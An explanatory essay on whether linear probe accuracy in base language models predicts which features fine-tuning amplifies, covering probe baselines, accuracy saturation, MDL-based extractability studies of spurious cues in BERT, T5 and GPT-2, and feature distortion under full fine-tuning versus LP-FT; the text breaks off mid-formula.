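# Linear Probe Accuracy in Base Models as a Forecast of What Fine-Tuning Amplifies

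## The forecast and how to tell whether it came true

A large language model gets most of its training in pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge, general collection of writing. The result is called the base model. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower dataset, for example until it answers questions politely or sorts a company's emails. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the numbers a model computes while processing a text and predicts from them some property of the text, such as its language. Probes can be used to examine the model at any point in its training.

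If a probe does well on a base model, the model already carries information about the property before being trained to act on it. The probe's accuracy might also predict that fine-tuning on a task that requires the property would amplify the existing signal rather than build a second one. This forecast would be useful before a training run, but the experiment is easy to misread because several different things can improve during fine-tuning, and a probe score can't be used to distinguish them.

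### Activations, directions and probes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from the lists and adds it to them. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. Pythia-410M, a small open model, has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers in each activation, so a sentence of 50 tokens produces 1,200 activations.

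An activation of 1,024 numbers is a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the model may represent and use, such as whether an email is a complaint. Suppose complaints and other emails form two clusters of activations. The line from the mean of the other emails to the mean of the complaints is then a direction for the feature, and a new activation's position along that line (its projection) measures how complaint-like the email is.

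Features may not take this form. The claim that they do is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. It lists enough counterexamples that the hypothesis is better treated as a useful approximation than as a law. The forecast needs only the weak version, and only for the features being forecast.

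Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named the linear probe and compared it to a thermometer, because many probes can be put into a network at once without disturbing what they measure. The model stays frozen while the probe is trained. For a yes-or-no feature, the probe computes w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and predicts "yes" when the result is positive. Training sets w and b using labelled examples. The feature is decodable if the probe's accuracy on other examples beats a suitable baseline.

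The weights w also define a direction, which may differ from the difference between the class means. The two directions match when the activations within each class scatter equally in all directions. When the scatter is uneven, the best probe gives less weight to the noisy directions. A comparison of a model before and after training therefore has to estimate the direction the same way both times. Otherwise, the direction can appear to rotate only because the method changed.

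### Amplification or a new direction

Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) defines parameter-efficient fine-tuning as freezing the model and training a small update to its weights. Both methods adjust the model until its outputs fit the new data, without specifying which internal signals to use.

If the base model carries a feature along a direction d, fine-tuning might amplify d, produce a new direction that carries the feature and has little overlap with d, or do some of both. Amplifying d means increasing either the separation of the classes along d or its effect on the model's output.

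To test the forecast, researchers first score a feature by how well a probe reads it at a chosen layer and token position in the base model, relative to a baseline, and record the probe's direction. They then fine-tune the model on data in which the feature helps predict the right answer. The forecast is that a feature with a high score will be amplified and that, across many features, those with higher scores will be amplified more. It covers only features that help predict the answer, because a base model has many decodable features and any one training run leaves most of them alone. The forecast fails if a readable feature ends up on a new direction, or if the amount of amplification is unrelated to the initial score.

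Theoretical work includes examples of both routes. In the setting of *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024), a network trains on detailed labels and then on coarser ones, and fine-tuning can only strengthen its response to features it already has. The paper sketches the proof of this step and omits the full version because it is nearly the same as an earlier proof. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, in a different setting, a small network gains a neuron during fine-tuning for a feature it didn't learn in pretraining, and keeps its old features intact.

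The forecast is consistent with both results, even though they look opposed, because one concerns features that are present before fine-tuning and the other concerns a feature that is absent. When probe accuracy is lowest, the forecast is almost true by construction, since a model cannot amplify a direction it does not have. A real test needs a feature that the base model represents well but for which training could still build something new.

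### Four outcomes that could pass for success

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to flag complaints among its customers' emails. A probe on the base model already identifies complaints fairly well. In the training set, the complaints happen to be long and the other emails short. After training, the model flags complaints as intended. Four separate claims might now be true.

Testing the tuned model on more emails of the same kind shows whether it is accurate, but not how it reaches its answers, since a model that had learned to count words would also pass.

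The model may rely on whether the email is a complaint, or it may rely on the email's length. To find out, the company needs conflict examples, in which the two cues point to different answers, such as two-line complaints and long letters of thanks. The model relies on whether the email is a complaint only if its output follows the content of these emails rather than their length. High test accuracy alone doesn't show this.

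The fine-tuned model may generalize from the feature, meaning that its behavior carries over to cases unlike the training data, such as complaints about a product launched later or emails in Spanish. Held-out cases of this kind measure generalization. A model that relies on the feature can still fail to generalize, because it may compute the feature correctly on familiar emails but not on strange ones. Success on held-out cases doesn't prove reliance either, since the model may be responding to length if the Spanish complaints are also long. Higher accuracy on familiar data can even accompany worse generalization. In the image experiments of *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), full fine-tuning was more accurate than a linear classifier on frozen features on familiar data (85.1% vs. 82.9%) but less accurate on unfamiliar data (59.3% vs.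 66.2%).

Finally, the tuned model may represent the feature along the same direction as the base model, but more strongly. This is amplification, and the forecast is correct only if it happens. The behavioral tests above can't establish this, because a model can pass all of them, including the conflict examples and the Spanish emails, while using a direction that did not exist in the base model.

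Checking for amplification requires measurements inside the model. One is the angle between the base model's direction and the direction re-estimated in the tuned model, usually reported as a cosine, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Another is the class separation along the base model's direction d, which is the distance between the two class means after projection onto d, divided by the spread within each class. The division is necessary because training can enlarge all activations, including noise, which widens the raw gap even if the classes overlap as much as before.

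Both of these describe the activations but don't show whether the later layers use them. To test that, the experimenter intervenes by adding a fixed amount of d to the activations, or projecting d out of them, and records how much the output changes. Doing this in both the base model and the tuned model shows whether the old direction's effect has grown.

The intervention can detect amplification that the other measurements don't. If fine-tuning changes only the layers after the one under study, the activations and probe scores at that layer stay the same, but the later layers may respond to d three times as strongly. An unchanged probe score therefore does not refute the forecast.

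Projecting out a probe's direction may not remove the information the probe used, though. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted the probe's direction from several small sequence models and then trained a fresh probe on what remained. The fresh probe recovered the original accuracy (1.000 before and after in one transformer, 0.987 before and 0.988 after in a model of another type). This can happen when an activation holds the same fact twice. If the activation is (y, y), a probe may use only the first number, and deleting that number makes the probe fail but leaves the fact in the second. Jiang concludes that deleting a single direction cannot show whether a model needs a feature. The forecast concerns the narrower question of whether the output depends on this particular direction. Deletion is still informative about that, provided that the experimenter compares it with deleting random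 directions along which the activations vary about as much.

### A worked example

Suppose two classes are equally common, and their activations follow a bell curve around each class's mean with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. In the base model, the means lie 2 units apart along d. The best probe puts its boundary halfway between them, so it misclassifies an example when noise carries it more than 1 unit toward the other mean. This happens 15.9% of the time, so the accuracy is 84.1%. In general, with means Δ apart, the best possible accuracy is Φ(Δ/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (2023) gives the equivalent formula for the error rate, Φ(−Δ/2), in a form that also covers uneven noise.

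If fine-tuning widens the gap along d from 2 to 6, a fresh probe scores Φ(3), or 99.87%. If the gap along d instead stays at 2 and a gap of 6 opens along a perpendicular direction, the means are √(2² + 6²) = √40 ≈ 6.32 units apart, and a fresh probe scores 99.92%. The two scores differ by about half an error per thousand test examples.

In the amplified model, the line between the class means still runs along d, but in the other model it is about 72 degrees from d (cosine 2/6.32 ≈ 0.32), because everything that training added is perpendicular to d.

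| State of the model | Gap along d | Gap at right angles to d | Fresh probe | Base model's probe | Cosine of mean difference with d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 1 |
| Amplification | 6 | 0 | 99.87% | 99.87% | 1 |
| New direction | 2 | 6 | 99.92% | 84.1% | 0.32 |
| Some of each | 4 | 4 | 99.77% | 97.7% | 0.71 |

So we cannot distinguish amplification from a new direction by a rise in a fresh probe's accuracy from 84% to 99.9%. Applying the base model's probe unchanged to the tuned model, as in the fifth column, should help distinguish them and takes little compute. (The table assumes that the midpoint between the classes has not moved. If it has, the probe's constant b is no longer correct, and refitting b alone or using a score that doesn't depend on the threshold avoids the problem.) In the last row, both outcomes occur together, which may well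 happen in a real model.

The old probe's output depends only on the projection onto its weights, so it cannot detect movement at right angles to them, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) points out. In that study's comparisons with the four largest rotations, 30 to 35 degrees, the base model's probe performance changed by at most about 0.01. A probe that still works is good evidence that the old direction still carries the feature, but it does not show whether training added anything alongside that direction.

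Angles also need a baseline. The same study found that unrelated directions rotated by comparable amounts, so a turn of 30 degrees may be general drift unrelated to the feature. A small positive cosine may also mean nothing. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) measured how closely the shift from fine-tuning aligned with a given trait's direction, and found an alignment of about 0.1 even in control runs on neutral data. Comparing whole activations is not enough either. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports cosines above 0.96 between the activations of base and tuned models, yet finds that fine-tuning disrupted particular features within them.

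### Why accuracy saturates

The formula Φ(Δ/2) also shows why probe accuracy stops being informative once the signal is strong. Widening the gap from 2 to 4 raises the best accuracy from 84.1% to 97.7%. Going from 4 to 6 adds about two points, and going from 6 to 12 adds little more than a tenth of a point. Accuracy depends only on how many examples fall on the correct side of the boundary, not on how far from it they are, so once nearly all of them are on the correct side, the classes can keep moving apart while barely changing the accuracy.

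Trained models reach this ceiling quickly. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed 37 early checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 1B for the difference between sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Mean accuracy reached about 95% by training step 4,000 and hardly changed over the remaining 32,000 steps or so.

Reblitz-Richardson instead adds random noise to the activations and records how much it takes to bring the probe's accuracy below 60%. Three versions of a model, tuned on moral stories, on bare moral statements ("Stealing is wrong") and on neutral text, had peak probe accuracies of 0.740 to 0.750. Their average noise tolerance differed more: it was 5.63 for the version tuned on bare statements, and 6.94 and 7.38 for the others. This shows that models with nearly the same probe accuracy can have different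 representations. I would not rely on the exact figures, because they are averages over 16 layers of one small model and noise tolerance reflects redundancy as well as separation.

This is a problem for the forecast because the most interesting features, those a base model already represents well, all have accuracies close to 100%. Ten features that score between 99.8% and 100% get almost the same prediction, even if the classes lie 6 units apart for one feature and 12 for another. The separation along d, in units of the spread, still distinguishes these features, so it is probably the better number to forecast from.

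### Layer, position and baseline

A model has a separate probe score for a feature at every layer and token position, and these scores can differ widely. Alain and Bengio found that in a 50-layer image classifier, the probe's error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Different features can also peak at different depths. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tracked five targets in one small model, and found that the difference between refusing and answering wrongly was clearest at the deepest layer, while the correctness of the answer was clearest around the middle.

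The direction also changes with depth. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the band of layers in which the concept takes shape, for 493 pairs of concept and model. The mean cosine was 0.285, lower than the 0.32 in the worked example, even though no fine-tuning was involved. Someone who took the base model's direction from layer 10 and the tuned model's from layer 14, because those were the best layers in each, could mistake a direction the base model already had at layer 14 for a new one. Jiang adds that once probes saturate, several layers tie for best and the choice among them is arbitrary. For both reasons, the layer has to be fixed before the comparison.

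Position matters because in most language models a token's activation can reflect only that token and the ones before it. A probe reading the first word of a complaint, "Dear", cannot tell that the text is a complaint. Researchers often read the activation at the last token of a prompt or average the activations over all tokens, and these choices can give different directions. Position also matters for images. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) probed a vision model patch by patch as it processed diagrams, and could read some properties only near the relevant node and others from patches throughout the background.

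Whether a probe's score is high depends on the baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. If 90% of emails are not complaints, a probe for complaints that always answers "no" scores 90. A probe on an untrained network is a stricter baseline, and it often does surprisingly well. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw probe error drop from 8% to 2% after the input passed through layers with random weights. Researchers also use control tasks, which test whether the probe can learn random labels.

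The baseline that matters most here is the text itself. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score available from simple surface facts the floor and the score available from the complete input the ceiling, and measures a probe by how much of the gap it covers:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the ceiling is 1, a probe that scores 0.95 over a floor of 0.90 recovers half of the gap between floor and ceiling. A probe that scores 0.80 over a floor of 0.50 recovers three fifths of its gap, so it is stronger evidence despite its lower score.

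Garg applied this to published probes, with mixed results. Letter patterns in place names are enough to predict world coordinates with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.61, but probes on Llama-2 did clearly better. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status scored 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored 0.92 to 0.98. On true and false statements, the text-only classifier scored near chance for most datasets but 0.97 to 0.99 for number comparisons, where the wording reveals the answer. Probes trained on those comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations still scored 0.97, against 0.49 for the text-only classifier. This is much better evidence that the model represents truth than any score within the number datasets.

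A text-only classifier can miss things that any competent reader would notice, so another option is to probe a different model on the same prompts. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this for a probe that predicted how a 70-billion-parameter model would respond. That probe peaked at 0.866. A probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced those responses still reached 0.72, apparently mostly because some prompts are more ambiguous than others.

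A before-and-after comparison of a single feature uses the same texts and labels both times, so the text-only floor stays the same and cannot explain a change in class separation. The floor matters earlier, when someone ranks features by their base-model scores to predict which ones training will amplify. If they don't account for the floor, the features that a word count could detect will rank highest, whether or not the model uses them.

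## Competing cues in BERT, T5 and GPT-2: features that are easier to extract are adopted sooner

A base model often carries several features that would help with the same task, and fine-tuning may strengthen only some of them. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to predict from the base model which feature the fine-tuned model would use. This was the first direct test of the idea in pretrained language models. It used older models (BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2, all released in 2018 or 2019), and the main task was to sort short sentences into two classes.

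Probes could read a good deal of grammar from BERT's activations, including who does what to whom, at over 90% accuracy. The study set out to explain why BERT's answers after fine-tuning often did not reflect this information. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues showed this failure in a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model accepted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words.

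Word overlap was a good cue in the training data, where 90% of the examples with this kind of overlap had the label "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first). By tracking who followed whom, the model could have got the other 10% right as well. Both cues were available, but the model used word overlap, the less reliable one, so a high probe score for the grammar was not enough to forecast that the model would use it.

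### A target feature and a spurious one

Lovering and colleagues reduced the problem to two yes-or-no features. The target feature always gives the correct label. The spurious feature usually accompanies the target in the training data but doesn't determine the label. In the earlier example of customer emails, the content of a complaint would be the target feature and its length would be the spurious one.

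The training set starts out half "yes" examples, which have both features, and half "no" examples, which have neither, so a rule based on either feature gets every example right. The experimenters then add "no" examples that have only the spurious feature, so that these make up 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the training set. The added examples are evidence against the spurious feature, and the same kind of example serves as a conflict example at test time.

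The hypothesis was that a model needs less of this evidence when the target feature is easy to extract from the base model compared with the spurious feature.

### Measuring extractability in bits

Because probe accuracy saturates, Lovering and colleagues measured extractability by minimum description length, which Voita and Titov (2020) had brought to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. It reflects both how well a probe finally performs and how much data it needs to reach that performance.

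Suppose Alice and Bob both have the model's activations for a set of texts, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the two possible labels are equally common and she uses no other information, each label takes 1 bit. If Alice and Bob share a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, or about 0.15 bits when p = 0.9.

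Alice and Bob have no shared probe at the start, so Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the second. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has all the labels. The description length is the total number of bits sent.

Suppose there are 100 emails, in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. The first block takes 10 bits for any feature. For an easy feature, a probe trained on 10 emails might give each correct label in the second block a probability of 0.9, and a probe trained on 40 might reach 0.99 in the third, for a total of about 15 bits. For a harder feature, the first probe might do no better than chance (p = 0.5) and the second might reach only 0.7, for a total of about 71 bits. Probes trained on all 100 emails could still be equally accurate for the two features.

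Voita and Titov found that a probe can be more accurate on random labels than on real ones. They trained probes on the bottom layer of ELMo, an older language model, to predict either each word's real part of speech or a tag drawn at random for that word. The probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. But the random tags had a longer description length, 302,000 bits compared with 173,000 for the real tags, because a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's tag. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in 8 of the 10 probe designs they tried, while description length ranked them correctly in all 10.

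For the contest between features, Lovering and colleagues divided one description length by the other:

relative extractability = description length of the spurious feature / description length of the target feature

A ratio above 1 means the target is the easier of the two features to extract. In the email example, the ratio is about 5 if the target is the easier feature and about 0.2 if it is the harder one.

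### The test on number sequences

The first experiment used sequences of ten numbers and a small recurrent network. The spurious feature was always whether the sequence contained the number 2. The four target features were whether the sequence contained a 1, whether it began with a repeated number, whether it had a repeated number anywhere, and whether its first and last numbers matched.

Detecting a 1 is about as easy as detecting a 2, with a relative extractability of 1.26. In this case the network made no errors on conflict examples once 0.1% of the training set (200 of 200,000 sequences) had the spurious feature alone. Checking whether the first and last numbers match is much harder, with a ratio of 0.001, and the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the training set contradicted it.

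The result fits the hypothesis, but the network had no pretraining, so it is evidence about what is easy to learn rather than what a base model already contains. The four ratios also fall into two clusters, one near 1 and the other at 0.002 or below. The exact values are not very meaningful either. The description length for matching first and last numbers was about 398,000 bits, roughly twice the number needed to send all the labels without a probe, because probes trained on the small early blocks overfitted and made confident mistakes on the next ones.

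### Twenty pairs of features in English sentences

The second experiment fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The target feature was whether a sentence obeyed one of three rules. The first rule is that verbs must agree with their subjects. The second is that words such as "ever" need a suitable context, so "no girl ever played" is grammatical but "a girl ever played" is not. The third is that a verb like "recognized" can appear without an object after it only in certain constructions, such as "I know what you recognized".

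Spurious features included the presence of particular words, sentence length, tense, and whether the nouns were singular. In "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman", for example, the verb agrees with its subject, and the noun right before the verb is singular. Changing "wound" to "wounds" breaks the agreement rule but keeps the singular noun, which makes a conflict example. Combining rules, sentence templates and cues gave 20 pairs of features. Each training set began with 2,000 sentences, and each experiment ran with three random seeds.

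The evidence needed to adopt the target feature is the smallest share of spurious-only examples at which the tuned model gets nearly everything right (an F-score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.99). In an earlier version of the paper, Lovering and colleagues found that models tended to need less evidence when the target was easier to extract relative to its competitor. Across the 20 pairs, the Spearman correlation between relative extractability and the evidence needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other.

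The final version is stricter and drops any pair in which the model couldn't learn each feature separately with at least 90% accuracy. Its correlations for the same measure are somewhat weaker. The table gives both sets of correlations, along with those for the target's description length alone, which should be positive if targets that are harder to extract need more evidence.

| Model | Relative extractability, earlier version | Target alone, earlier version | Relative extractability, final version | Target alone, final version |
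|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 | −0.79 | 0.68 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 | −0.71 | 0.04 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 | −0.55 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.29 | −0.11 |

GPT-2's correlation is weak (−0.29) and not statistically significant. This may be partly because the measure can take only seven values (one for each share tested), so many of the 20 pairs tie. The final version's main result instead uses the average F-score across all the shares. On that measure, relative extractability correlates with success at 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5, all significant.

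With only 20 pairs, a correlation of −0.82 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to −0.9, and a correlation of −0.50 with one from about −0.1 to −0.8. The pairs also share three grammatical rules, so they carry less information than 20 unrelated pairs would. The direction of the effect in BERT and RoBERTa is fairly secure, but its size is uncertain.

### Why the competitor matters

Two of BERT's pairs show the advantage of the ratio. In both, the target feature is subject–verb agreement in simple sentences, with description lengths of 150 and 113 bits. In the first pair, the spurious feature is that grammatical sentences open with particular words, such as "often". This feature takes only 12 bits, so the ratio is 0.08. In the second, the spurious feature is that the verb agrees with the nearest noun, which takes 305 bits and gives a ratio of 2.7. A forecast from the target's score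 alone would be nearly the same for both pairs, while relative extractability predicts that the first needs far more counterexamples.

In general, models learned the target feature when the ratio was high, even if no training example favored it over the spurious feature. When the ratio was low, they relied on the spurious feature until a large share of the training data contradicted it.

A likely explanation is that training changes a model's weights in response to its errors. If the spurious feature is easy to learn, the model soon uses it to get most training examples right, and little error remains to push it toward the target feature. Spurious-only examples keep the error high because a model that relies on the spurious feature gets them wrong. On this account, how quickly the model could learn the target by itself matters less than whether it learns another feature first.

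The experiment's design probably exaggerates the difference, though. The target features were variations on three rules, so their scores covered a narrow range (8 to 21 bits in RoBERTa and 93 to 443 in BERT), which limits how strongly they can correlate with anything. BERT's spurious features ran from 12 to 319 bits, even without two outliers above 3,000. In RoBERTa, the spurious feature's score alone predicted the average F-score almost as well as the ratio did (0.80 against 0.83).

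T5 is an exception. In the final version, the target's description length alone predicts the average F-score better than the ratio does (−0.91 against 0.57). If the dropped pairs are restored, the ratio is again slightly better (0.67 against −0.57), so which measure is better for T5 depends on at most two of the 20 pairs. T5 may also behave differently because Lovering and colleagues fitted it with a classification layer, although it was pretrained to output text.

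Even so, the results mean that scoring a feature by itself isn't enough for a forecast, because another feature that predicts the same labels may be easier for the model to use. The obvious competitors are surface features of the text, such as its length or opening word, which served earlier as a baseline that a probe has to beat. Lovering and colleagues propose that a base model encodes a feature "sufficiently" if the feature is as available to it as surface features are.

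All four models learned the target in all 20 pairs, even those with a low ratio, once the training set contained enough counterexamples. In these experiments, extractability predicted how much evidence the models needed to learn the target.

### Extractability is not linear probe accuracy

Lovering and colleagues computed the extractability scores by training classifiers without freezing any of the model's parameters. Training each classifier was a short fine-tuning run that could change the model's activations, whereas a linear probe only reads them. A feature might have a short description length because the base model already has a clear direction for it, or because training can build a new direction quickly. The score does not distinguish these two cases, but the forecast depends on the distinction.

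The result is also less surprising because the study used how quickly a model learns each feature separately to predict which one it learns when both are present. This is useful, but a frozen probe would have been a harder test because it would have had to predict the outcome of fine-tuning without any fine-tuning. According to the paper's appendix, the accuracy of the same classifiers had no predictive power, as one would expect if almost every feature scored near the ceiling.

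Lovering and colleagues say a model "uses" a feature if its predictions are consistent with that feature. They didn't compare directions before and after training, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning amplified them.

The English test sets had no sentences with the target feature but not the spurious one, because such sentences are often impossible to write. A correct "ever", for example, needs a word like "no" somewhere before it. A model that answered "yes" only when both features were present would therefore have scored perfectly, so consistency with the target is weaker evidence here than it sounds. With the number sequences, where target-only examples were available, networks could learn to recognize a hard target alongside the 2 and still miss it when the 2 was absent.

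Lovering and colleagues also state that they haven't shown that extractability causes models to use a feature. Something else, such as how often a feature was useful during pretraining, might produce both. They suggest training a model on an intermediate task that makes a feature more extractable, then checking whether the model adopts it sooner during fine-tuning.

### Earlier and later tests

An earlier experiment on images used a method closer to linear probing. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained linear decoders on frozen layers of two image classifiers with random weights. Color was the easiest feature to decode, then shape, then texture. They then trained the networks on images whose label could be predicted from either of two of these features. After training, color was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture,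 the same order as before training.

Although the losing feature predicted the label perfectly, training sometimes made it less decodable than it had been in the untrained network. This is a problem for any forecast based on one feature's score, because training weakened a feature that was both decodable and useful. The evidence is limited because three features give only one ranking to predict, and a network with random weights is not a base model.

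*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) pretrained versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and fine-tuned them on 20 ambiguous tasks. Grammatical features became decodable after relatively little pretraining, but the models needed far more before fine-tuning favored those features over surface cues. The standard RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, favored them with some regularity.

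Which of two competing cues a model adopts may also depend on the kind of network. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), linear models were relatively unbiased between an easily available cue and a more reliable one, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer biased them toward the available cue. A linear probe trained on ambiguous data might therefore use a different feature from the one a fully fine-tuned model adopts.

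The most direct follow-up replaced labelled examples with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates text and receives a score for it. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) rewarded GPT-2 for writing a positive continuation of a film review if the prompt had the target feature and a negative continuation if it didn't. In one task, the target feature was a high rating at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after the rating.

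The six such tasks had relative extractability between 0.19 and 5.64. When the training prompts did not distinguish the features, reward on conflict prompts was higher for tasks with more extractable targets. Tasks with less extractable targets also needed more spurious-only prompts. Those with the most extractable targets needed none, while those with relative extractability of 0.65, 0.57 and 0.19 needed 1%, 5% and 50%.

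Cruz and colleagues also tested prompts with the target alone, with mixed results. For most of the harder targets, adding spurious-only prompts to training did not teach the model to respond correctly to the target alone. In the hardest task, the model seems to have ended up writing negative text whatever the prompt. These results support the worry that a model can pass the usual conflict test without learning the target as a separate feature. The analysis leaves out runs that failed to reach a high reward on prompts with neither feature, so it describes only training that worked reasonably well.

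Evidence from larger models is less direct. Cruz and colleagues saw a similar trend in GPT-2 large, but hardware limits led them to use the small model's extractability scores. *MultiContrievers* (2024) cites a 2022 finding that the extractability of gender in language models predicts gender bias when they resolve pronouns or classify biographies. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data. Each had learned accidental correlations from it, such as leaving out a friendly opening line when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". The smallest model followed them most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

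The Tülu results make it unlikely that competition between cues is a weakness only of small models. They don't show whether extractability predicts which cue a model adopts, because *Chunky Post-Training* didn't measure extractability. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* tests similar competition between cues in newer models, using both frozen linear probes and fine-tuning, and the two methods only partly agree on which features are strong.

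## How full fine-tuning distorts pretrained features, and what training the head first changes

Fine-tuning can distort a feature even when no other feature competes with it. Suppose a base model already has the feature a task needs, so that a linear probe gets every example right, including examples unlike the training data. Full fine-tuning can still produce a model that is right on inputs like the training data and wrong on others. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains why. The study used image classifiers that are now old and small, but its argument is short enough to check by hand, and recent theory still builds on it.

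The head is a classifier's last layer. Like a linear probe, it computes a weighted sum of the activations below it. A new task usually has new labels, so developers attach a new head with random weights. Full fine-tuning trains that head together with all the pretrained layers. The alternative is to freeze the pretrained layers and train only the head. Papers on fine-tuning call this linear probing too, although the probe is then part of the finished classifier rather than a tool for measurement.

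### Why features change only where there is training data

Kumar and colleagues analyzed a model with two layers and no nonlinear steps:

f(x) = v·Bx

The input x is a list of d numbers, the matrix B turns it into k features, and the head v takes a weighted sum of those features. For a training example with input x and target y, the squared error is (v·Bx − y)². One step of gradient descent with step size η changes B by

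ΔB = −2η (v·Bx − y) v xᵀ

To see what this does to the features of some other input u, multiply both sides by u:

ΔB u = −2η (v·Bx − y) (x·u) v

x·u measures how much the two inputs overlap. If they are at right angles, x·u is zero and the features of u do not change. Over a whole training set, B therefore changes only on the span of the training inputs, which is every input that can be built by scaling and adding them.

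The head has no such restriction, because v multiplies the features of every input. Training adjusts v and B together until they fit each other on the training inputs. On inputs outside the span, the new head is applied to the old features. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

### A worked example with one feature

In a simple example, the input has two numbers, x1 and x2, and the base model has one feature, B = (1, 1), whose value is x1 + x2. The true function is also x1 + x2, so the feature is perfect and the correct head is v = 1. But x2 is zero in every training example, and the new head starts at 0.1.

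On the training data, the model's output is v·b1·x1, where b1 is the first entry of B. It fits the data perfectly as soon as v·b1 = 1. Many pairs satisfy this, such as v = 1 with b1 = 1, or v = 0.5 with b1 = 2, and the pair that training reaches depends on the route. If the steps are very small (a limit called gradient flow), the two numbers change at the rates

dv/dt = c·b1·(1 − v·b1)  and  db1/dt = c·v·(1 − v·b1)

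where c is a positive constant. Multiplying the first rate by v and the second by b1 gives the same expression, so v² and b1² grow equally fast and v² − b1² never changes. It starts at 0.01 − 1 = −0.99. At the end v·b1 = 1 as well, so v² − 1/v² = −0.99, which gives v ≈ 0.79 and b1 ≈ 1.27. The second entry of B is still 1, because no training example involved x2.

| | Head v | Feature's response to x1 | Feature's response to x2 | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
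|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| After full fine-tuning | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| After fitting the head first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both outputs should be 1, but the fine-tuned model is exact on x1 and 21% too low on x2. With B frozen, only v = 1 fits the training data, and that value is also correct for x2. Full fine-tuning from there changes nothing because the error is already zero. Training the head first and then the whole model is called LP-FT (linear probing then fine-tuning).

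Full fine-tuning amplified the base model's feature. The feature's response to x1 grew by 27%, and the head's weight on the feature grew almost eightfold. No new direction could appear, because the model has only one feature. But the feature's response grew only where there was training data, so a researcher who checked for amplification only on inputs like the training set would see the forecast confirmed and miss the error on x2.

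Stopping early would not help, because the output for (0, 1) equals v, which climbs from 0.1 to 0.79 and gets no closer to 1. If B learns at a tenth of the head's rate, the same algebra gives v ≈ 0.96, so training the features more slowly helps.

The starting head can determine whether the feature gets stronger or weaker. If v starts at 2 instead of 0.1, the model's outputs are too large at first, and training ends near v = 1.82 and b1 = 0.55, so the response to x1 falls by almost half. The base model and its perfect probe are the same in both cases, so the probe's score alone can't forecast what happens to the feature. A good probe shows only that a solution exists in the old features, and ordinary training may not find it.

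### The theorem and the assumption behind it

Kumar and colleagues' main theorem extends this to many features. It assumes that the true function has the form v\*·B\*x and that the pretrained features B₀ are good, meaning that they lie within a small distance ε of B\* once rotated to match it. The training inputs span only part of the input space (say 5,000 dimensions out of 10,000, with 100 features), while new inputs can vary in every direction. Then, at every moment of full fine-tuning,

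√(OOD error) ≥ s · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ² / ‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

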